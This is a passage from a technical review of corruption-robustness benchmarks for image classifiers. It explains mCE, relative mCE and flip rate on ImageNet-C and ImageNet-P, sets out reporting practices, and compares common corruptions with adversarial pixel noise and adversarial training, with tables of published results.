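| JPEG | 60.7% | 77 | 132 |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, an average of about 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7. Rounding can explain the difference, since each entry may be off by up to half a point.

Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption error by AlexNet's mean error on the same corruption gives ResNet-50's own mean error. This is about 61.5% for defocus blur (0.75 × 82.0%), 63.8% for zoom blur and 55.3% for pixelation. ResNet-50 mislabels fewer images under pixelation than under defocus blur, but its corruption error is higher on pixelation because AlexNet also makes fewer mistakes there. JPEG compression has the same corruption error as pixelation, 77, but ResNet-50's mean error on it is only about 47%. Corruption errors are useful for comparing two classifiers on the same corruption, but finding which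 corruption causes a classifier the most errors requires its error rates before division by AlexNet's.

The division also gives the corruptions unequal weight. Lowering the mean error by one percentage point reduces the corruption error by 1.8 for brightness but only by 1.1 for impulse noise. These weights depend on AlexNet's error rate for each corruption, not on how often cameras produce it. An evaluator who knows that fog is far more common than frost in a roadside camera's images can weight the corruptions accordingly, but should report that score separately from the standard one.

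### Relative mCE and the step from AlexNet to ResNet

A classifier can have a low mCE just because it is accurate to begin with. The relative corruption error removes this head start by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

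The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think that the clean error is subtracted only once from each five-severity total. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the published results fit that version. For defocus blur, with AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%, the bracketed formula gives (61.5 − 23.9)/(82.0 − 43.5), or about 98, close to the published 97. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 77.

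The two scores can point in opposite directions, as these invented numbers for a single corruption show:

| | Clean error | Mean corrupted error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44% | 84% | 40 points |
| New model | 24% | 67% | 43 points |

The new model's corruption error is 100 × 67/84, or about 80, which is clearly better than the baseline. Its relative corruption error is 100 × 43/40, or about 108, which is worse than the baseline. The new model is still the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted images.

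Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. The table lists their results roughly from older to newer designs. Its last column, the mean flip rate, comes from a different test, described below.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
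| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error and mCE fell substantially, while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement on corrupted images came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that corruption robustness had barely changed. This conclusion covers only the networks up to ResNet. In the same paper, DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from more parts of the network, also did better on relative mCE. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error.

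The conclusion also depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. By the figures above, AlexNet's accuracy fell about 35 points, from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's fell about 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. As a proportion, however, AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, so ResNet-50 looks clearly more robust. Neither measure is wrong, but these figures are not enough to support the claim of "no progress in robustness".

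Relative scores have two further weaknesses. A program that returns "cat" for every image has the same error with or without corruption, so its relative mCE is 0, the score of a perfectly robust classifier. The denominators can also be small, which turns modest differences in added error into large scores. For example, JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, and SqueezeNet's relative corruption error on JPEG is 229. That score accounts for nearly half of the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 exceeds 100.

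A newer example shows why any measure of loss has to be reported with the clean error. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) proposes a training method that favours the parts of a network whose outputs change least under corruption. For ResNet-50, the method lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, which corresponds to roughly 3.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrowed by about 4.6 points, of which 1.2 came from the drop in clean accuracy.

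### Flip rate and nearly identical frames

A classifier run on video may keep changing its label although the scene hardly changes. ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, tests for this. It turns each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames that change only slightly from one frame to the next. The ten types of change are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilting and scaling.

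For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the label changes:

$$\text{FP}^f=\frac{\#\{(i,j) : j\ge 2 \ \text{ and } \ f(x_{i,j})\ne f(x_{i,j-1})\}}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, and the numerator is the number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's. Suppose a classifier labels five frames "fire engine", "fire engine", "tow truck", "fire engine", "fire engine". The label changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. For the two noise types, each frame adds fresh noise to the clean image instead of altering the previous frame, so the evaluator compares each later frame with the clean first one. The same five labels would then give 25%.

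A classifier's flip probability is the fraction of steps in an image sequence at which its predicted label changes. Dividing it by AlexNet's flip probability for the same perturbation type gives the flip rate, and averaging the flip rates over the ten types gives the mean flip rate. For zoom blur, ResNet-50's flip rate is 72% and AlexNet's flip probability is 5.94%, so ResNet-50 changes its label at about 4.3% of the steps, or more than once per sequence on average. For scaling, ResNet-18 changes its label at 15.6% of the steps.

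The flip rate formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that returns "tow truck" for every frame of a fire engine never flips, and one that switches permanently to a wrong label halfway through a sequence flips only once. Flip rate and mCE can also rank networks differently. For example, VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower mean flip rate.

Hendrycks and Dietterich add a second measure, the top-5 distance, which tracks changes in the list of the five most probable classes. The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. They write that batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal values, made VGG-19 less robust to these small changes. The network's mean top-5 distance worsened from 78.6 to 80.5, but its mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1.

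Some researchers score these sequences by accuracy instead of counting flips. In *LCA*, a paper on classifiers that learn new classes over time, Tran, Vargas and Than (2026) describe CIFAR-100-P as a test of prediction stability, but they average accuracy on it with accuracy on CIFAR-100-C to get one robustness score. Accuracy is a poor measure of stability because a classifier that labels 80% of all frames correctly could have a flip probability of 0 if its errors fill whole sequences, or about 40% if they fall on scattered single frames.

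### How reporting choices change the number

Papers can report the 2019 results for ResNet-50 as an mCE of 76.7, a relative mCE of 105.0, a mean error of about 61% or a mean accuracy of about 39%. The mCE itself depends on the choice of baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which makes the mCE equal to the mean error. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses that baseline and averages over all 19 corruptions, including the four meant for validation. With the same baseline, ResNet-50 would have an mCE of about 61 on the standard 15 corruptions.

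That paper also reports a score without the four noise corruptions, which is sensible because its training method adds random pixel noise. This score covers 15 corruptions, with Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate replacing the three noise types in the standard 15.

The AlexNet errors in the 2019 paper are for ImageNet-C, so researchers working with the small CIFAR images often need another baseline. *DFM-X* (2023) divides a classifier's errors by those of a baseline model, so a score of 1 means "equal to the baseline". A score of 0.8 can't be compared with an mCE of 80 on ImageNet-C, or with a score from a paper that uses a different baseline.

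Mean accuracy is easier to understand than mCE and needs no old network as a reference, but mCE has a long record of published results. The two usually rank classifiers the same way, but not always. For example, if a new training method lowers the mean error on brightness by 3 points and raises it on impulse noise by 4, the overall mean error gets slightly worse while the mCE gets slightly better, because mCE gives more weight to each point on brightness.

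An mCE also depends on the AlexNet errors used as its denominators. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it names the earlier paper whose AlexNet errors and data preparation it adopted. If an evaluator regenerates the images and then divides by AlexNet's errors on the original files, the numerator and denominator are measured on different images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* reports the plain average error alongside the mCE, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) adds mean accuracy. Either figure lets a reader check the result without AlexNet.

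Averaging over all severities can rank classifiers differently from using severity 5 alone. In an invented example, classifier A has error rates of 20%, 25%, 35%, 55% and 80% at severities 1 to 5, and classifier B has 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%. A is slightly better on average, at 43% against 44%, but B is 15 points better at severity 5. Using severity 5 alone suits an evaluator who cares about heavy degradation. It also avoids the mildest levels of CIFAR-10-C, where the "defocus blur" kernel is not a real disc. But it leaves out the light corruptions that most cameras produce most of the time.

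Severity-5 results are common in work on test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives during the test. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses only severity 5 and averages over 15 corruptions. The standard ImageNet-C procedure tests a fixed network, so an adapted network's score belongs in a separate column. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* makes this distinction clear. It updates the network's internal statistics using 32 images with the same corruption and severity, and marks every score obtained after the update with an asterisk.

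Yang and colleagues report ImageNet-C results in three ways in one paper. One table gives mCE. Another gives top-1 accuracy, with a baseline of 39.2%, which is consistent with ResNet-50 averaged over all five severities. A third gives accuracy at severity 5 for networks with test-time adaptation, where a method called Tent reaches 37.3%. The last two figures don't imply that Tent does harm, because the 37.3% comes from only the most heavily corrupted images.

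Scores measured at the same severity may still not be comparable. For EATA, another adaptation method, Yang and colleagues report 42.1% on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Nam and colleagues report 21.0% for EATA with ResNet-50 when each test run contains a single type of corruption, and 31.9% when the type changes during the run. An adapting network learns from the images it has already processed, so its accuracy depends on their order and the batch size, as well as on the architecture and the method's settings. Comparing EATA with another method is meaningful only if one team ran both under the same conditions. In their comparison of training methods, Yang and colleagues took some results from the original papers and reran other methods themselves, so small differences in that table deserve little weight.

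**Averages or results for each corruption.** Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two networks that process images at several scales at once. The networks' mCEs were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.6, but the first was noticeably better on noise. When they ran a noise-removal filter on every image before classification, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter probably also removed fine detail from images that had no noise, and the resulting errors outweighed the gains on noisy ones. The filter might still be worth using for a camera whose main problem is noise, but only separate results for each corruption could show that.

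Averaging over several test sets creates the same problem on a larger scale. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images. The average mCE over four test sets fell from 74.4 to 71.9. The mCE fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-C but rose by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, the set with deliberately unfamiliar corruptions.

### The minimum a report should state

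A published score on corrupted images should come with the following:

- the edition of the test set, the image size, and whether the files are the originals or regenerated;
- the corruptions and severities in the average;
- the clean top-1 error of the same network, with the same preprocessing;
- the mean error for each corruption, before any division;
- the baseline and its errors, if the score is an mCE;
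- whether the network trained on any of the test corruptions or adapted itself during the test.

The undivided errors are the most useful item, because a reader can convert them into any of the other averages. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to six decimal places, so a reader can easily compute an mCE from the undivided errors. But a reader can't recover severity-5 results from errors averaged over severities, so the full set of 75 error rates belongs in an appendix.

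## How corruptions differ from adversarial pixel noise

Accuracy under adversarial pixel noise, which is published for many classifiers, can't replace a corruption test. Adversarial pixel noise is usually much smaller than a corruption, and training against it raises accuracy on some corruptions but lowers it on others.

An attacker starts with a correctly labelled image $x$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, which is the largest norm the change $\delta$ may have. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label $y$ a lower probability. At each step, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction. The attacker then pulls back any value that has left the budget, an operation written $\Pi_\varepsilon$.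 For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\varepsilon\big[\,\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\,y)\big)\big].$$

Adversarial training, the main defence, runs such an attack during training and teaches the network the correct labels of the attacked images.

### Size, free parameters and dependence on the classifier

| | Common corruption | Adversarial pixel noise |
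|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change | the benchmark's designers, once for everyone | an attacker, separately for each image |
| Size on CIFAR-10 | for example, an ℓ2 norm of 5.5 for brightening by 0.1 | customary budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
| Free parameters | one or a few, plus random draws for some types | all 3,072 pixel values |
| Spatial frequencies | fine detail or coarse structure, depending on the type | depend on the network under attack |
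| Dependence on the classifier | none | the attacker searches for one classifier's errors |

Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness steps, is a mild change, but it lies outside the guarantees for both customary budgets. Its ℓ2 norm is 11 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and its ℓ∞ norm is about three times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 guarantee covers uniform brightening only up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.009$, or about 2 steps, and the ℓ∞ guarantee covers 8 steps. The classifier may well label the brighter image correctly, but only a separate test or proof can show that.

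A corruption test also leaves out many possible changes to an image. Blurring an image through every radius from 0 to 8 produces only a single path of images. An attacker can change any of the image's 3,072 pixel values independently, so a classifier that is correct at every blur radius may still fail on an image very close to the original.

Wang and colleagues describe common corruptions as model-agnostic, whereas making adversarial noise requires knowledge of a specific model. A corruption score therefore depends only on the network and the test files, while accuracy under attack also depends on the attacker's skill.

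### Fine detail and coarse structure

The effect of a corruption also depends on which spatial frequencies it changes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail such as fur or gravel. For example, the row of pixels 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 is a constant 0.5 plus a rapid alternation of ±0.1. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes the alternation and leaves the constant, while brightening the row by 0.1 raises only the constant.

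Blur and pixelation mostly remove high frequencies. Fog adds a smooth cloud texture at low frequencies. Reducing contrast shrinks all frequencies by the same proportion, but most of a photograph's variation is at low frequencies, so most of the change is too. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured this for each corruption $c$ as the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

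$$\frac{\lVert H(c(x)-x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c(x)-x\rVert_2^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Uniform brightening has a share of 0. With their filter, which keeps 27² of the 32² frequency components of a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise has a share of about 71%.

"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" proposes that training against pixel noise makes a network depend less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. Fine detail is ordinarily useful for classification. In one of the paper's experiments, ImageNet classifiers reached 50% accuracy using only high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see. Small pixel changes can overwrite these patterns, so a network trained on noisy or attacked images learns to ignore them. This should help when a corruption destroys fine detail and hurt when it alters the coarse structure the network now depends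 on.

To test the idea, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were far more accurate at high frequencies but somewhat less accurate at the lowest. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with a low-pass filter on its input, which removes fine detail from every image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

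| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 90.6% |
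| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The last column is good evidence for the frequency account. The filtered network was not trained on noise or attacks, but it also improved on noise, blur and pixelation and got worse on fog and contrast.

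Adversarial training also made the network less sensitive to defocus blur, even though it lowered accuracy on blurred images by a point. The blur reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with almost 12 for the ordinary network. This smaller drop did not quite make up for the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy, which was 9 points lower.

Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also worsened the mCE, with the ordinary network as the baseline, from 100 to 108. The ordinary network makes few errors on brightness and fog, so any increase there raises the mCE sharply. Adversarial training increased the error on brightness from 5.1% to 13.0%, which gives a corruption error of about 255. The corruption error for fog was about 273.

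The frequency account has limits, especially for coarse corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as the fog corruption. Accuracy on images with the fog corruption itself, at severity 5, fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can't learn to ignore coarse structure as easily as fine detail, because coarse structure carries so much of a photograph's information.

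The frequencies in adversarial noise depend on the network being attacked. PGD produced changes with more high-frequency content than natural images have when it attacked the ordinary network, but its changes to fool the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies, much like natural images. Removing fine detail with JPEG compression is therefore a poor defence, since an attacker can search the remaining frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so an evaluator can't assume that the pattern in the table holds for every classifier.

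Training can avoid the trade-off between fine and coarse corruptions. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes both as corruptions. Average accuracy rose to 86.1% and mCE fell to 64, with gains on every corruption except pixelation.

### What errors in noise imply about attacks

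The closest link between the two kinds of robustness involves Gaussian noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two labels is a flat plane. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

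$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than the noisy copies on which the classifier is 99% accurate.

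The distances differ so much because random noise spreads across 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary, while an attacker puts the whole change into that direction.

The decision boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Errors can also be closer than predicted for individual images. For a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies, from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246.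 An attack aimed at a chosen label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024.

Part of the argument is a theorem that holds for any network. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a misclassified input. This bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, so the formula remains an approximation for the clean image.

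Frequent errors in Gaussian noise are a strong sign that adversarial errors are nearby. Infrequent errors are only weak evidence of safety, because under the linear formula, keeping the nearest error 0.5 away at $\sigma=0.1$ requires an error rate of $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. Testing one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images cannot confirm a rate this low. The argument covers only Gaussian noise, and Ford and colleagues call the relationship more complicated for other corruptions.

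Testing on noisy images can expose a false claim of robustness to attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker, so the standard search failed although nearby errors remained. Noise tests take little compute, and large reported gains against attacks are suspect if the defence shows no gains in noise.

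Training on noise gives some protection against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it improved robustness moderately, but less than adversarial training did. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) report that their noise-trained ResNet-50 did very well on ImageNet-C, but its accuracy under attack improved only slightly.

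The stored JPEG files can hide much of the benefit of noise training. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the same corruption at five severities. Its average accuracy was 67.5% on images generated in memory and 40.3% on the stored files. An ordinary network averaged 40.3% and 36.6%. Noise training therefore gained 27 points in memory but less than 4 on the stored files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images. Results on noise training can conflict just because one team generated the images and another downloaded them.

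### Whether adversarial training helps against corruptions

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3% and on the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. Their results for the adversarially trained network match those of Yin and colleagues to within about 0.1 points on every corruption, so both papers almost certainly tested the same network, and their results count as one piece of evidence.

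Mu and Gilmer (2019) got the opposite result on MNIST-C, a dataset of corrupted handwritten digits. Their baseline, a simple network trained on clean digits, had an accuracy of 99.22% on clean images and 91.21% on corrupted ones. They compared it with four published defences: two networks trained against adversarial attacks and two alternative designs, a capsule network and a generative model. All four did worse than the baseline on MNIST-C. The adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 79% to 82%.

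The likely reason is a shortcut that only works on MNIST, where almost every pixel is close to black or white. A network can round each value to 0 or 1 at a threshold of about 0.5. An attacker who can only raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 then achieves nothing, but a corruption that raises the background from 0 to 0.6 turns it white. Ford and colleagues saw similar failures in an adversarially trained MNIST network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. Photographs have many intermediate values, so this failure may not carry over to them. But it shows that a network can become robust within an ℓ∞ budget in a way that is useless, or even harmful, outside it.

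For photographs, much of the disagreement about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions comes from the budget used in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that earlier researchers usually downloaded networks trained for the customary attack budgets and never adjusted the budget for corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks with many different budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% at the customary 8/255, 82.7% at 1/255, and 83.4% with a tuned ℓ2 budget.

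The proposed explanation is that larger perturbation budgets in adversarial training reduce clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The network with the best corruption score is therefore not the one most robust to attacks, and an evaluator who picked a classifier by its adversarial accuracy could easily choose the wrong one for corrupted images.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for the network Ford and colleagues used, but slightly reduced it for the network Kireev and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. Even with tuned budgets, adversarial training, noise training and a gradient penalty all lowered accuracy on fog and contrast in their comparison, as the frequency account predicts.

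The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy, and the best ℓ2 adversarial training gave 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets using the test corruptions, which could have inflated the gains, but they report the same results when using the four validation corruptions instead.

Rusak and colleagues tested a downloaded, adversarially trained network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on elastic transformation and JPEG compression, and much less accurate on other corruptions. They note that this contradicts an earlier study, which found gains on elastic and JPEG distortions using 100 ImageNet classes. The studies differed in the number of classes, the training budget and how they chose the distortions, so comparing them can't show why their results disagree.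 For photographs of ordinary size, the available results for adversarial training range from a large loss to a gain of about one point.

AugMix, which trains on varied image alterations, is a strong competitor to adversarial training. With AugMix and an added penalty for inconsistent predictions, Kireev and colleagues reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the 100-class ImageNet-C. Adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal values as well as the image's pixels raised accuracy to 89.6% and 61.1%. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful as an addition to varied image alterations than as a replacement for them.

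Training with simple Gaussian noise also worked well if half of the images stayed clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was then 85.0%, compared with 80.5% when every training image was noisy. CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, so these scores don't measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. A network trained only on noise of one strength did worse on both weaker and stronger noise.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) compares adversarial training with R-Blur, a method that imitates human peripheral vision by blurring an image and weakening its colours away from a chosen point. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.008 was more robust against attacks, but R-Blur was up to 7 points more accurate on average on common corruptions. R-Blur also adds Gaussian noise to each image before blurring it, so its training images resemble some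 of the test corruptions, which may explain part of its advantage on them.

### Newer and larger models

Some newer studies use "adversarial" for changes that this section would class as corruptions or semantic perturbations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its six groups of "attacks" were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, artistic renditions and the ImageNet-C corruptions. None searched for pixel noise within an ℓp budget, and the paper leaves gradient-based attacks to future work. Its results therefore can't show whether robustness to pixel noise carries over to corruptions.

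They are still informative about robustness to large, visible changes. The score is the attack success rate, the share of images the model first classified correctly but mislabels after the change. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one about 13.4 points lower. Because larger models usually train on more data, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together. The effect of data then shrank to about 0.5 points, but the effect of model size was still 12.5. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, had a rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images, far fewer than some competitors used.

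They also trained three ResNet-50 networks on images covered by geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not masks in new colours. This shows that robustness to one visible change may not transfer to another, even when both are of the same general type.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks trained to resist adversarial attacks sort images into the same categories as people do. The study used four ImageNet classifiers trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with accuracies under attack between 42.2% and 62.3%. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers give different labels with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two labels.

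Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own pictures, which is about chance. Two classifiers that always disagree can't both match the same person, so their agreement rates must average 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Another 17 robust classifiers, which played no part in creating the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap is evidence against assuming that a network trained to withstand small pixel changes will also recognise what people recognise when an image changes visibly. It doesn't predict a score on ImageNet-C, because the pictures were not corrupted photographs.

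## Judging what a good corruption score shows

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved since 2019, when ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision network of about 7 billion parameters with an mCE of 19.6. It compares large pre-trained networks by keeping each one fixed and training only a linear classifier on top to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Learned from | Clean accuracy | mCE | Approximate loss of accuracy under corruption |
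|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4% | 19.6 | 4 points |
| PEcore | images and text | 89.3% | 22.7 | 7 points |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3% | 24.1 | 6 points |
| AIMv2 | images and text | 87.9% | 29.5 | 11 points |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 89.1% | 30.0 | 13 points |
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9% | 31.2 | 11 points |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 87.9% | 33.0 | 14 points |
| Franca | images | 84.8% | 40.0 | 16 points |

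The last column is a rough conversion from mCE. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so an mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an error of about 15.5%, or an accuracy of 84.5%. By the same measure, the 2019 ResNet-50 lost about 37 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison with 2019 is slightly inexact because the networks in the table received images 448 or 512 pixels wide, while the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide.

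Networks of ordinary size do much worse. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, and 50.7 after adding their method. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for an older one with 99 million. These are probably mCEs too, since a lower mCE is better and the paper treats 42.5 as at least as good as 42.6.

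The best mCE in *VLM-RobustBench* for answering questions about images is 62.9 on one set of questions and 85.0 on another. Both figures are calculated relative to another vision-language model instead of AlexNet and averaged over 49 corruptions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

### Augmentation, pretraining and adaptation

**Augmentation** means randomly altering training images while keeping their labels, so that the network learns to give the same answer despite the changes. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean top-1 error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.2%. The error was 41.0% for a published network that combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which uses a second neural network to alter each image. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix lowered a smaller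 network's error from 27.0% to 11.1%.

**Large-scale pretraining** uses far more images than ImageNet contains. Many images collected from the web are out of focus, heavily compressed or enlarged from small originals, so the training data probably includes common corruptions without anyone adding them. Model size alone does not explain the scores. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have about 7 billion parameters and were both trained on images without text, but their mCEs are 19.6 and 31.2. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and does worse than either.

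**Test-time adaptation** changes the network while it is in use. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales an internal value $z$ to $(z-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the training images. Fog shifts these internal values, so the training $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit. Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch of foggy images corrects much of the shift without labels. Tent also adjusts the network's scaling parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Low entropy means the network puts most of the probability on one class.

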